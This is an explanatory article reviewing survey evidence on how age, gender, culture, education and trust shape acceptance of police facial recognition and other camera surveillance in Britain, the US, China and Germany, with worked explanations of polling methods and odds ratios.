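# Why people judge surveillance technology differently: age, gender, culture, education and moral imagination

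## What are people judging, and how is their acceptance measured?

Biometric surveillance is the practice of watching or identifying people by bodily features such as the face, often without their participation. Its most disputed form is facial recognition by the police. People disagree about whether it is acceptable, and their views vary partly with age, gender, country, schooling, trust in the police and the ability to imagine being the person watched. Most of what researchers know about these differences comes from surveys, whose results also differ. In Britain, almost two in three people opposed police use of such technology in one poll, while more than four in five Londoners supported it in another. Much of this difference comes from which use the pollsters described and the words they chose.

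### A police van on a shopping street

On a Monday in May 2026, London's Metropolitan Police parked a van on a busy street in Victoria, set up temporary cameras and put out signs to warn pedestrians. Few of the tourists, shoppers and office workers walking past seemed concerned, Reuters reported in *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The software converted each face into a numerical template and compared it with those of about 17,000 people on a watchlist, which the police compile mainly from custody photographs. The system destroys the template of anyone who doesn't match. If it finds a match, it alerts an officer in the van, and colleagues on the pavement approach the person. Officers questioned one man that day and let him go, and about half an hour later they handcuffed another and took him into custody.

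Live facial recognition scans the faces of passers-by and compares them at once with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition is used after a crime to compare a stored image of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's CCTV, with a database. Every force in England and Wales can run retrospective searches, according to the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Officers can also photograph someone they have stopped and check the face from a mobile phone. Nearly everyone whom live recognition scans is an indirect stakeholder, a person affected by a system they do not use.

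A respondent who approves of "facial recognition" with phone unlocking in mind is approving of something quite different from the van. The software is similar, but the phone compares one face with one template, which the owner recorded on purpose. The van compares each face with the whole watchlist, so every additional pedestrian or name adds another chance of a false match. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, which makes about 51 billion comparisons against a list of 17,000.

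### Four things that one answer can mix together

If a shopper in Victoria tells a pollster that the facial recognition van is fine, that could be a value judgment, meaning a judgment that a practice is right, wrong, fair or harmful. It could also be a preference, because the shopper likes the feeling of safety or does not mind the camera. The two can easily differ. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports a February 2026 poll of adults in England and Wales for the Daily Mail, in which 64% supported a government plan for 40 more vans but only 54% expected to feel safer with the vans on their own high street. At least one respondent in ten therefore backed the vans without expecting to feel safer.

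A third ingredient is whether people believe the system works. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police, told Reuters that those three million scans produced ten false alerts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) reported that more than 90% of matches in British police trials had been incorrect. The technology had changed in between, but the rates are also calculated differently. Chiswick's is per face scanned, while the older one is per match. Two people with the same values could reach opposite verdicts on the van because each has seen only one of these numbers. When Ipsos asked people to choose between privacy and catching criminals, it also let them answer that the technology would not help to reduce crime, and 17% did.

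Consent is a person's own permission for what others do to them, so it also differs from support for a policy. Nobody in Victoria asked the pedestrians for their consent. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 70% would permit police use in criminal investigations and 46% thought the public should have the chance to consent or opt out, so at least 16% must have held both views.

Survey researchers use *acceptance* to mean what a person says about tolerating or supporting a use of surveillance technology. That answer may reflect approval, indifference or resignation.

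Moral imagination is the ability to see that one's own view of a situation is limited and to picture it from other positions and in other possible futures. A shopper who sees the van uses it when wondering how the stop would feel to someone the software had matched by mistake, or how the street would feel if such cameras stayed permanently.

### Who answers, and what they can answer

In a probability sample, researchers choose respondents at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, drew its 2025 sample from a panel of 22,029 people recruited through their home addresses. It invited 9,676 of them and kept 3,920 replies. It had invited extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales, so it then weighted the answers, counting some more and others less to make the sample resemble the population. Weighting made the results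 less precise, so the 3,920 replies carried about as much information as 2,706 unweighted ones would have.

Most commercial pollsters use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys online. Weighting can make up for a shortage of young men on such a panel, but it cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. For example, people who regularly give their opinions online may be more relaxed than others about sharing data. Open questionnaires, which anyone may fill in, are weaker still. The Scottish Police Authority's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025) drew 2,694 responses in under four weeks. In what appears to be the same exercise, 49% were comfortable with police use and 48% uncomfortable. Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland* presented this as the view of the Scottish public, though Police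 Scotland said that any decision would first require a consultation using recognised polling methods.

The same people also respond differently to general questions and concrete scenarios. In June 2026 the polling company Public First asked Londoners about the police using AI "generally", and 33% were in favour and 40% against. Yet 60% or more supported almost every specific use it then described, according to Public First's *Polling Headlines* (2026). The poll was about AI in general, not facial recognition. Describing a use also adds a purpose as well as detail, so the higher support is not purely an effect of wording.

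The answer options matter as well. The Home Office's questionnaire, *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, describes a van much like the one in Victoria and offers four answers: "always", "usually", "sometimes" and "never" acceptable. Three of the four express some acceptance. On that scale, 88% found the van at least sometimes acceptable, while 64% of the same respondents supported police facial recognition on an ordinary support-or-oppose scale.

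Measured acceptance also depends on how undecided people are counted. On the Ada Lovelace Institute's question about consent, 46% agreed, 28% disagreed and 26% had no strong feelings or did not know. A journalist could accurately report that fewer than half want a right to opt out, or leave out the undecided and report that 62% of people with a view want one. Interviewers can also shrink the undecided group by not reading out some of the answer options. In the London mayor's policing survey, they read out "neither support nor oppose" but record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it.

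### Raw differences, odds ratios and adjusted differences

In Public First's poll, 43% of Londoners over 65 supported police use of AI in general, compared with 27% of those aged 18 to 24. The raw difference, before adjusting for other factors, is 16 percentage points.

Academic papers often give an odds ratio instead. The odds of support are the share who support divided by the share who do not:

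- over-65s: 0.43 / 0.57 = 0.75
- 18 to 24: 0.27 / 0.73 = 0.37
- odds ratio: 0.75 / 0.37 = 2.0

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here the ratio is 2, but the percentage of older people in favour is only 1.6 times that of younger people. The same percentage-point gap also produces a larger odds ratio as support approaches 100%. In 2022-23, about 88% of Londoners over 65 and 74% of those aged 15 to 24 supported using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals, based on the gaps reported in *Overall, most Londoners support the MPS' use of Live Facial Recognition*, from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC). This 14-point gap is smaller than the previous one, but its odds ratio is larger, at 2.6.

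An adjusted difference is the gap that remains when a statistical model holds other measured factors constant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of older people and 30% of younger people trust the police, and that at every age 55% of those who trust the police support police use of AI, compared with 15% of those who do not. Support is then 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 15 = 43% among older people and 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 15 = 27% among younger people, which matches Public First's figures. The difference adjusted for trust is zero, because older and younger people with the same level of trust are equally likely to support police use of AI. Age may still matter, since growing older may be part of what makes people trust the police.

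### How British polls reach different answers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, commissioned what it called the first British survey of its kind in July 2019. Face Int, which sells facial verification, paid the pollster Opinium for two more recent sets of figures. *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reported levels of support across the UK, and in August 2026 *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported figures for London. MOPAC's own survey of Londoners is a useful comparison. *Public Attitude Survey (PAS) Q4 2025-26* gives the wording, and *Public Voice Performance Overview* gives the latest result.

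| Poll | Sponsor | Sample | Question | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2019 | The institute | 4,109 UK adults, YouGov online | Purposes for which use "should be permitted, assuming that appropriate safeguards are in place" | 70% for criminal investigations, 49% for day-to-day policing |
| Opinium, UK, 2026 (Tarre) | Face Int | 2,000 UK adults online | Support for use by police and security forces; press reports omit the exact wording | 73% |
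| Opinium, London, 2026 (Jaffer) | Face Int | Londoners; the report gives no number | Support for some use by police forces; the report omits the exact wording | 70% |
| MOPAC, year to June 2026 | Mayor's Office | Random sample of Londoners | Support or oppose the Met using it to "identify those who commit violent or other serious offences" | 77% |

The headline figures are misleadingly similar, because they come from different questions. The 2019 respondents had to assume safeguards and tick the uses they would permit. The 70% who ticked criminal investigations were mostly endorsing something like a retrospective search, since the institute's example was finding suspects in CCTV footage from crime scenes. (One chart in its report prints 63% for the same item.) Only 49% ticked day-to-day policing, which the institute illustrated with football matches and carnivals and which is closer to the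 van. But 71% of the same sample agreed that police should be able to use the technology in public spaces "provided it helps reduce crime". That proviso asks respondents to assume the technology reduces crime, and people also agree with a statement more readily than they tick a box in a list. Three months later, in a poll for the Royal Society of Arts, almost two in three Britons disagreed with police using AI such as facial recognition to identify suspects (The Star, *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech*, 2019). Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in one summer. The word "AI" and the absence of any promised safeguard are more likely causes, though the two polls differ in too many ways to be sure.

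What people read or hear just before a question can also influence their answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in its introduction that the technology "sometimes has imperfections". MOPAC's interviewers begin by saying that live facial recognition "helps to prevent and detect crime", and add that the system deletes the images of people who do not match. MOPAC has the better sample, since its contractor speaks to around 1,600 randomly chosen people a month (Opinion Research Services, *MOPAC Public Attitude Survey*), but random selection does not correct for a leading introduction.

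The vendor's poll shows how the same answers can support opposite headlines. Tarre's headline announced strong support, but nearly six weeks earlier McDonald (2026) had used what appears to be the same survey for *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*. According to the company's text in Ethical Marketing News' *Britons want a say on facial recognition*, 61% worried that errors could wrongly implicate "individuals", which McDonald reported as respondents' fear for themselves. In the same poll, 54% said the technology gave them an eerie sense of "Big Brother" watching, and 54% agreed that people who had done nothing wrong should not worry, so some respondents must have agreed with both. Face Int's commercial interest is also more complicated than wanting high numbers. It sells identity verification, and its list of uses grouped bank identity checks (71%) and phone unlocking (67%)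 with policing, without separating live from retrospective searches.

London looks a little warier than the country in the Opinium figures: 72% want the public to have a say, against 69% nationally, and half see a risk of racial bias, against 39%. If the London respondents are the Londoners in the national sample, there were perhaps 260 of them, giving a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the first gap but not the second. More than half also wanted police use limited to cases with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. This is conditional acceptance, which depends on the purpose, place, operator or safeguards, and advocates leave out the conditions when they restate the result. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told Jaffer that the vast majority oppose police experimenting on them without their say, and that Londoners can imagine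 being falsely flagged by a machine. Opinium's reported questions measured worry about errors, which people can feel without imagining themselves in that position. On the other side, the Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* cites 85% of Londoners as backing the technology "to keep them safe", a purpose that appears in none of MOPAC's three questions on the subject.

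A slanted question can still show changes in opinion if the pollster keeps repeating it. MOPAC's 77% for identifying violent criminals probably overstates unprompted support, but it was down from 84% a year earlier. If the wording stayed the same, the question's introduction cannot explain that fall. Trust in the Metropolitan Police fell from 74% to 70% over the same period.

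## How large are the differences between groups, and do they survive closer analysis?

The Home Office survey of January 2025 is the best evidence on how groups in England and Wales differ, because it used a random sample. It found that 64% of people supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Few felt strongly, with 14% strongly in favour and 4% strongly against, and a quarter took neither side or did not know. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that separate studies by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, King's College London and the Alan Turing Institute found much the same.

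### Who supports and opposes police use in England and Wales

People aged 55 and over, heterosexual people and White people were more likely than others to support police use. Men, people aged 16 to 34, Black people, graduates and people who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or another minority sexuality (LGB+) were more likely to oppose it. Men were therefore more opposed than women but not detectably less supportive, which can happen when more women are undecided.

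The Home Office also asked about specific police uses: searching a database after a crime, scanning a crowd from a van, and using a phone to check the face of someone officers had stopped. Older people and White people were more likely to call each use "always" or "usually" acceptable. Gender differences were less consistent. Men were more likely than women to say that scanning a crowd for suspects is never acceptable, but also more likely to approve of phone checks. Graduates were warier than non-graduates of crowd scanning and phone checks, but the two groups' views on searches after a crime did not detectably differ.

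Some of these groups also differ in what they expect to do. If they knew the police were using live facial recognition in an area, 17% of people would consider avoiding it or spending less time there, and another 4% would stay away completely. Members of ethnic minorities were more likely to give one of these two answers. Men, younger people, LGB+ people and graduates were more likely to consider avoiding the area.

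The Home Office listed only statistically significant differences, meaning those that would rarely arise by chance if the groups held the same views. The smaller a group is, the larger the gap must be to count as significant. About 1,800 men and 2,100 women answered, so by a rough calculation a gap of four percentage points in their support would have been significant. With only 233 LGB+ respondents, the gap between them and heterosexual respondents had to reach about eight points. A group can therefore be missing from the list because it differs little from others or because too few of its members took part.

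### How large the gaps are

Ipsos (2026) put almost the same question to 970 adults aged 18 to 75 a year later, in the online poll that also asked about 40 new vans. Its detailed tables give a sense of scale:

| Group | Support police use | Oppose police use | Support 40 more vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 54% | 22% | 57% |
| Aged 35 to 54 | 54% | 22% | 62% |
| Aged 55 to 75 | 65% | 12% | 72% |
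| Men | 58% | 21% | 63% |
| Women | 57% | 16% | 65% |
| Graduates | 59% | 20% | 66% |
| Non-graduates | 56% | 18% | 62% |
| White | 58% | 17% | 66% |
| Ethnic minorities | 57% | 24% | 57% |
| Income under £20,000 | 52% | 18% | 62% |
| Income £55,000 or more | 67% | 14% | 75% |

The oldest group was 11 points more supportive than the youngest, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Men and women were almost equally supportive, but 6% of women and 1% of men answered "don't know", which fits the Home Office's finding. The gap in support between the lowest and highest income groups was at least as large as the gap between the youngest and oldest. Differences in support between education levels were too small to distinguish from chance in a poll of this size.

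All of these gaps are modest. More than half of every group in the table supported police use, so the best guess about a stranger's opinion is "support", whether they are 25 or 70.

The groups also overlap. Young people are more likely than older people to have degrees, to belong to an ethnic minority and to identify as LGB+, so one underlying difference could show up as several raw gaps. The Home Office warned that demographic characteristics do not necessarily cause the attitudes that go with them, and that other variables may explain the differences better. It promised a fuller analysis. The raw results have already informed policy. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) cites the survey as context for a planned law and a new oversight body.

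Raw figures can sometimes limit how much one characteristic could explain. MOPAC's figures for 2022-23, published on the city's open-data site, the London Datastore, show that 80% of Londoners supported using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals, compared with 58% of LGBT+ Londoners. Age could explain part of this 22-point gap if LGBT+ respondents were younger on average. But support among Londoners aged 15 to 24, the least supportive age group, was only six points below the average. Even if every LGBT+ respondent had been in that age group, age would explain only about six of the 22 points, assuming that it affects LGBT+ people and others alike.

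### Four countries compared

National differences can be larger. For *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the UK and the US in August and September 2019. They recruited participants through more than 100 mobile apps, which offered small rewards such as vouchers or extra features. Quotas closely matched the sample to the age and gender mix of each country's internet users aged 18 to 65, but people who answer surveys inside apps may be unusually fond of technology.

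The main question was "In general, do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?" Kostka and colleagues left out the 8% who had never heard of it, so the results describe the other 6,099:

| | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
| Oppose in general | 9% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Accept private use | 71% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
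| Accept government use | 51% | 38% | 42% | 37% |

Acceptance was 29 points higher in China than in Germany, but only 13 points higher for government use. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from other uses, such as unlocking phones, which 78% of Chinese respondents had come across.

Opinion also depended on who runs the system. In China, 60% would accept the central government as the provider, but only 17% would accept a private company. The US figures were much closer, at 35% and 30%. In each country, between 48% and 58% would accept a partnership between the government and a private company.

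Respondents' answers may not always reflect their views of facial recognition. Kostka and colleagues acknowledge that some people in China may have hidden their opposition for fear of the state. In Germany, a fifth of respondents reported seeing facial recognition in streets and stations, though only one station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it. Many of them had probably seen ordinary cameras.

### What remains when people share the same beliefs

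Kostka and colleagues next fitted a separate ordered logistic regression for each country. The factors included demographic characteristics, experience of facial recognition and beliefs about its consequences. Answers ranged over five steps from strong opposition to strong acceptance, and the model estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a more accepting answer, holding the others constant.

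| Factor | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No clear difference | No clear difference | Older slightly more accepting | Older slightly more accepting |
| Gender | Women more accepting | Men more accepting | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| High income | More accepting | Less accepting | More accepting | More accepting |
| More education | No clear difference | More accepting | No clear difference | No clear difference |
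| Ethnic minority | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| City resident | No clear difference | Less accepting | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Thinks it more reliable than other identification | Odds ratio 2.16 | Odds ratio 1.83 | Odds ratio 2.10 | Odds ratio 2.70 |

No characteristic raised or lowered acceptance in all four countries. Some of the scattered results may also be flukes. Kostka and colleagues marked a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it up to 10% of the time, so two or three of the 24 demographic comparisons would pass even if no group differed. About ten passed, which is more than chance would explain, but any single one is weak evidence. (In their discussion they write that younger people are generally more accepting. Their regression found the opposite in Britain and the US and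 no clear difference elsewhere.)

Beliefs had larger and more consistent associations with acceptance. In Britain, the odds ratio for reliability was 2.10, which would turn 40% acceptance into about 58%. In every country, people who expected privacy violations or discrimination were less accepting, and those who expected greater efficiency were more accepting. Believing that the technology improves security was associated with twice the odds of acceptance in Britain and three times the odds in Germany. The odds ratio printed for China is 1.0, which would mean no effect, but the text reports a significant association in all four countries, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

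Comparing these odds ratios exaggerates how much more beliefs matter than demographics. The model measures age in years, so its odds ratio compares people born one year apart, while the ratio for reliability compares everyone who holds the belief with everyone who does not. Even an odds ratio as small as 1.01 per year, for example, compounds over 40 years to 1.01⁴⁰ = 1.49, enough to raise acceptance from 40% to 50%. That 10-point difference is close to the raw gap between young and old in the Ipsos poll.

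The result for ethnicity has a similar problem, because the model puts all minorities in each country into one group. In London Datastore figures, support for using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals was seven points above average among Asian Londoners and five points below average among Black Londoners. An analyst who combined the two groups would find little difference from the average.

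Beliefs also have an advantage as predictors because they are so closely related to acceptance. Someone who already likes facial recognition will readily agree that it is reliable and improves security. The survey measured beliefs and acceptance at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

### The same pattern in face-based login

*What Determines the Acceptance of Digital Identity and Facial Recognition-Based Technologies?* (Martin and Metzger, 2025) also found that demographics were weak predictors, though it studied logging in to online services, not surveillance. The researchers surveyed 651 people in eight European countries in 2023. Respondents watched a video about a prototype app that checks a selfie against a stored profile, and later chose their three preferred ways of logging in from a list that included facial recognition. Age, gender, education, income, minority status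 and living in a city made no significant difference to whether they chose facial recognition. Their country did make a difference, and people who worried more about online privacy were less likely to choose it.

Martin and Metzger's study could have missed real differences between groups, so it is weaker evidence against them than it appears. Respondents were recruited through the project partners' personal and professional networks, and 87% had been to university or were still there. Only about 20 described themselves as belonging to an ethnic minority, which makes the estimate for them so imprecise that their true odds of preferring facial recognition could be anywhere from a third of White respondents' odds to three times as high.

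With other factors held constant, respondents chose about one fewer of the nine favourable descriptions of the app for every 40 years of age. But older people were also slightly more willing to switch to the app once the model accounted for country, and Martin and Metzger considered the two results too inconsistent to support an effect of age.

Such unevenness is common in research on attitudes to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that researchers often examine age, gender and education, but that the effects of these factors depend on the social setting and the type of AI.

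### Why a gap that disappears can still matter

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of older people and 40% of younger people believe cameras make them safer. At every age, 80% of those who believe this accept the cameras, compared with 30% of those who do not. Acceptance is then:

- older people: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70%
- younger people: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50%

The raw difference is 20 points, but as in the invented example about trust in the police, it falls to zero once a regression holds the belief constant. Age could still be responsible for all 20 points, if being older leads people to believe that cameras protect them. Statisticians would then call the belief a mediator and say that age has a total effect of 20 points and a direct effect of zero.

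The same figures would appear if the belief followed from acceptance, with people who already accept cameras coming to believe that they make the streets safer. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could show a random half of the older people convincing evidence that cameras do not make them safer. This might cut the share of believers in that half from 80% to 40%. Acceptance should then fall from 70% to 50% if the belief drives it, but stay at 70% if the belief only follows from it.

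Whether a researcher should control for something depends on what could have caused what. Family background can influence both a person's schooling and their opinions, so it makes sense to hold it constant when estimating the effect of a degree. Age is different because people's beliefs, income and education may partly result from when they were born, but cannot have caused it. Unless the sample is skewed, controlling for these things shows how the age gap arises, not whether it is real. Much the same is true of gender.

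In Martin and Metzger's study, each step up a five-point scale of enthusiasm for technology multiplied the odds of preferring facial recognition by about 1.35. When they also controlled for whether people had already used it, the figure fell to 1.16 and was no longer statistically significant. They reasoned that enthusiasm still mattered, because enthusiasts are more likely to have tried the technology. That is sensible, but the same argument applies to age and gender. All their models of preference for facial recognition held enthusiasm and privacy concerns constant, so the estimates for age and gender leave out any influence that works through those attitudes.

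Kostka and colleagues' main regression has the same limitation. It can show whether people with similar beliefs and experience differ by age or ethnicity, but not how much the groups differ overall. If members of a minority are less accepting of facial recognition because they expect more discrimination from it, the model attributes most of the difference to that expectation and little to minority status.

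A belief can explain more of the gap between groups when they differ more in holding it and when it affects acceptance more strongly. In the invented example, the belief is 40 points more common among older people and raises acceptance by 50 points, so it accounts for a 20-point gap (0.4 × 50). In the Ipsos poll, 58% of people aged 55 to 75 said they would feel safer with the vans on their high street, compared with 50% of those aged 18 to 34. Even if feeling safer raised support by the same 50 points, this eight-point difference would account for only four points of the two groups' 15-point gap in support for the vans.

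Other answers in the poll differed more by age. One in five of the younger group and one in 20 of the older group would feel less safe. Asked to choose, 64% of older people and 43% of younger people would accept less privacy in public to help the police catch more criminals. That answer is so similar to supporting the vans that it explains little of the age gap. Doubts that the technology works can explain almost none of it, because 18% of the younger group and 16% of the older group thought it would not help to reduce crime.

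## Why are older people often more accepting of police cameras, and when does the pattern reverse?

In most British surveys, people over 55 support police facial recognition somewhat more than young adults do. In the United States the gap has been wider. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, questioned 4,272 randomly chosen American adults in June 2019. Smith (2019), in *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*, broke down the results by age:

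| Age | Trust the police to use it responsibly | Acceptable for assessing threats in public spaces | Not acceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 49% | 42% | 24% | 17% |
| 30 to 49 | 52% | 55% | 17% | 16% |
| 50 to 64 | 59% | 65% | 11% | 11% |
| 65 and over | 67% | 76% | 6% | 8% |

The oldest group was 34 points more accepting than the youngest. About half of that gap came from young people who rejected the practice, and about a quarter from young people who were unsure. Even among under-30s, clearly more people approved than objected.

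Opinion has moved since then. The polling company Morning Consult asked about 2,000 registered voters in June 2019, and a new sample in August 2025, whether they supported facial recognition software in general. *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) reports that support rose from 42% to 48%, especially among young voters, whose views are now closer to those of older voters. The question was not about the police, so the age gap Pew found may still exist. Morning Consult even expected older Americans to be "more of an obstacle" to the technology's spread, reasoning that they probably travel less and so encounter it less often at airports.

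### Crime, trust, police stops and familiarity

Older people's support for police cameras may owe more to wanting offenders caught than to fearing for themselves. In Public First's London poll of June 2026, 81% of over-65s thought Britain was not tough enough on criminals, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 24. Catching criminals was a priority for 71% of over-65s and 38% of under-25s, who more often chose protecting victims. Older people were also less likely to have been victims of crime in the past year (5% of over-65s, compared with 21% of under-35s). However, people can fear a crime they have never suffered, and the published results include no measure of fear.

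Neither motive fits the results of the London mayor's 2022-23 survey very well. According to MOPAC, support for using live facial recognition to find people wanted by the courts was 14 points higher among over-65s than among 15-to-24-year-olds. The gap was still 12 points when the purpose was to find people who were a risk to themselves. If attitudes to criminals produced the age difference, the gap should have shrunk much more, although people tend to repeat their answers when asked several similar questions in a row.

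Trust in the police could explain why the gap persists across purposes. Smith notes that older Americans have warmer views of the police. In three focus groups with 36 Londoners, older participants found officers on foot patrol reassuring, while younger ones felt wary of them, according to The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026). Trust also predicts acceptance. Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford (2020) analysed a survey of Londoners and found that judgments about the police mattered much more than concern about crime. They did not report results by age, so their work supports only the link between trust and acceptance.

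Pew's figures also suggest that trust explains only part of the age gap in acceptance. The oldest and youngest groups differed by 18 points in whether they trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. Even if trust turned every objector into a supporter, that would explain only 18 of the 34 points in acceptance. At least 9% of over-65s found the practice acceptable without trusting the police to use it responsibly. Trust might explain a little more than this, because the figures don't show how strongly people trust or distrust the police, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

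Young people may also face more risk from police cameras. Someone who expects the police to stop them has more reason to worry about a false match. In Public First's poll, 39% of 18-to-24-year-olds thought the police had too much power and 34% too little, while Londoners as a whole were more likely to say too little than too much. Young people were also more likely to have been to a protest in the past year (21%, against 13% overall), and police might scan the crowd at a protest.

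The closest thing to a direct test is an online survey of 3,216 adults that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned in February 2025. Comfort with police facial recognition was similar among people who had reported a crime, people who had been arrested or convicted, and people with no experience of the justice system. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the smallest group had 86 members, too few to detect a difference of less than about ten points, and a past arrest is a poor measure of whether someone expects to be stopped soon.

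The ICO's survey also found no significant difference by age. Among those aged 18 to 25, 59% were comfortable with police use, compared with 62% to 66% in the older groups. Each group had only a few hundred members, so the survey could easily have missed a real gap of seven points. Its results are consistent with the modest differences in other British polls, but not with a gap as large as the one Pew found in America.

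Knowing more about biometrics does not explain why older people are often more accepting of police cameras. In the ICO's survey, 62% of people over 55 had little familiarity with fingerprint, face, iris, voice and gait recognition, compared with 32% of younger people. Yet 72% of those aged 76 and over thought society benefited from police facial recognition, compared with 56% of those under 36. In Pew's survey, young and old were about equally likely to have heard of facial recognition.

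The Police Foundation's participants had grown used to CCTV and number-plate cameras, but argued about live facial recognition because it felt newer and more personal. Familiarity therefore also helps explain why some cameras are easier to accept than others. It explains much less about differences by age, because young Londoners have lived with CCTV all their lives.

Trust has the best evidence of the four explanations, and a tougher attitude to offenders may also contribute. Older people's support is still conditional. In Public First's poll, over-65s were the most supportive of police AI, but 70% of them wanted it only to assist officers, with people making the important decisions, compared with 56% of all Londoners.

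### When the older person is the one being watched

A pensioner who walks past a police camera van has little reason to think that the police are looking for them. But many older people refuse to have cameras in their own living rooms that use software to detect falls and call for help. *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults' Acceptance* (Tham, Brady and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 studies of people who were mostly over 60 and living at home. This evidence is about care, not policing, but it shows the reverse of older respondents' usual position.

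Privacy was the main objection. People described feeling watched or spied on, and several mentioned Big Brother. Participants in one study blocked the lenses, hid behind furniture and walked backwards so the camera could not detect their faces. One person had told nobody about their incontinence and was embarrassed that a camera might reveal it. Others resented the idea of someone knowing when they napped, or feared that relatives would use the footage to move them into a care home.

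Fear of lying helpless after a fall made older people more willing to have cameras at home. People who had already fallen, or had survived a heart attack or stroke, were also more willing. In one experiment, older people at first preferred sensors that did not film them, but changed their minds when researchers asked them to imagine a dangerous situation at home, such as a fall. Some thought a camera would give them more privacy, because the alternative was living with other people in a care home. Acceptance also rose when software blurred the images or residents could decide when the camera was on, and it tended to grow as people got used to the system.

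Nearly everyone in these studies was old, so old age cannot explain why some welcomed the cameras and others refused them. Acceptance varied with whether people felt they needed help, what the camera might reveal and who would see it. Many thought the cameras would suit people frailer than themselves. In one study, 95.5% agreed that such a system would be useful in later life, 25.3% thought it would be useful to them now, and only 15.5% were willing to use it now. Older people may likewise find police cameras easier to accept if they picture them as aimed at somebody else.

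That last step is a conjecture. Most of the 50 studies relied on interviews or discussions, some with as few as five older people, and the review left out younger people's answers. A living room also differs from a street in many ways besides who is being watched. *Attitudes related to technology for active and healthy aging* (Offerman, Fristedt and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the missing comparison between age groups, using a survey of a random sample of 2,121 Swedes in their thirties, fifties and seventies. The oldest group was the least interested in activity sensors and smart homes as aids to healthy ageing, and the least likely to want technology to feel safe. These devices need not include a camera, but the result shows that older people are not more accepting of monitoring in every setting. In Japan, older people were also less accepting than younger ones of AI that reads emotions.

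The most striking reversal concerns government cameras inside the home. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, asked 2,000 Americans whether they would favour the government installing cameras in every household to reduce domestic violence, abuse and other crime. Only 14% did, but support was 29% among people under 30, 20% among those aged 30 to 44 and 6% among those over 45. People reading the question could easily picture a victim whom the camera would protect. That protection might appeal especially to the young, given young Londoners' concern for victims, though Public First was asking about police priorities in another country.

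Cato suggested instead that people over 45, who grew up during the Cold War, may have learned to fear a powerful state from news reports about Soviet surveillance. But largely the same generations were the most accepting of police facial recognition in Pew's survey, so the Cold War theory doesn't by itself explain why they would object to surveillance at home but not on the street.

The reversal could also be partly false. Some members of opt-in panels answer carelessly to collect a reward. When Pew asked 11,114 opt-in respondents a few trap questions, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Insincere respondents tend to say yes to everything, and they disproportionately claim to be under 30. Cato does not explain in its article how it recruited its sample. If a tenth of its supposed under-30s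 were insincere and favoured every proposal, genuine support in that age group would be about 21%. If a quarter were, it would be about 5%, and the age difference would disappear.

Another Cato result fits this suspicion. More than half of the people who supported a digital currency issued by the central bank also favoured cameras in homes, compared with 2% of those who opposed the currency. Cato saw a shared willingness to give up privacy for security, but people who agree with everything would produce the same pattern. The politics site Good Authority describes a similar case, in which an opt-in poll seemed to show that many young Americans denied the Holocaust, but Pew found very few who did in a random sample. A random-sample survey that asked about both home cameras and police cameras would show whether young people really are more accepting of the first and less accepting of the second.

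### Is it age, generation or the times?

If the age difference in a survey is real, it may arise because people become more accepting as they grow older, or because people born earlier have always been more accepting. Events also change opinion across all ages, which researchers call a period effect. A single survey cannot separate ageing from generation, because everyone who is 65 in 2025 was born around 1960.

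In the invented example below, acceptance in 2025 rises from 50% at age 25 to 70% at age 65. The other columns give three possible results of repeating the survey in 2045:

| Age | 2025 | 2045, ageing only | 2045, generation only | 2045, generation plus an event that adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 45 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 65 | 70% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

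If only ageing matters, acceptance among people who were 25 in 2025 rises from 50% to 60% by the time they are 45. If only generation matters, their acceptance stays at 50%, and people who are 25 in 2045 are less accepting than that. A second survey in 2045 can distinguish these two cases, but not the first from a third that produces the same figures, in which each generation is less accepting than the one before but some event, such as a wave of violent crime, has raised everyone's acceptance by ten points.

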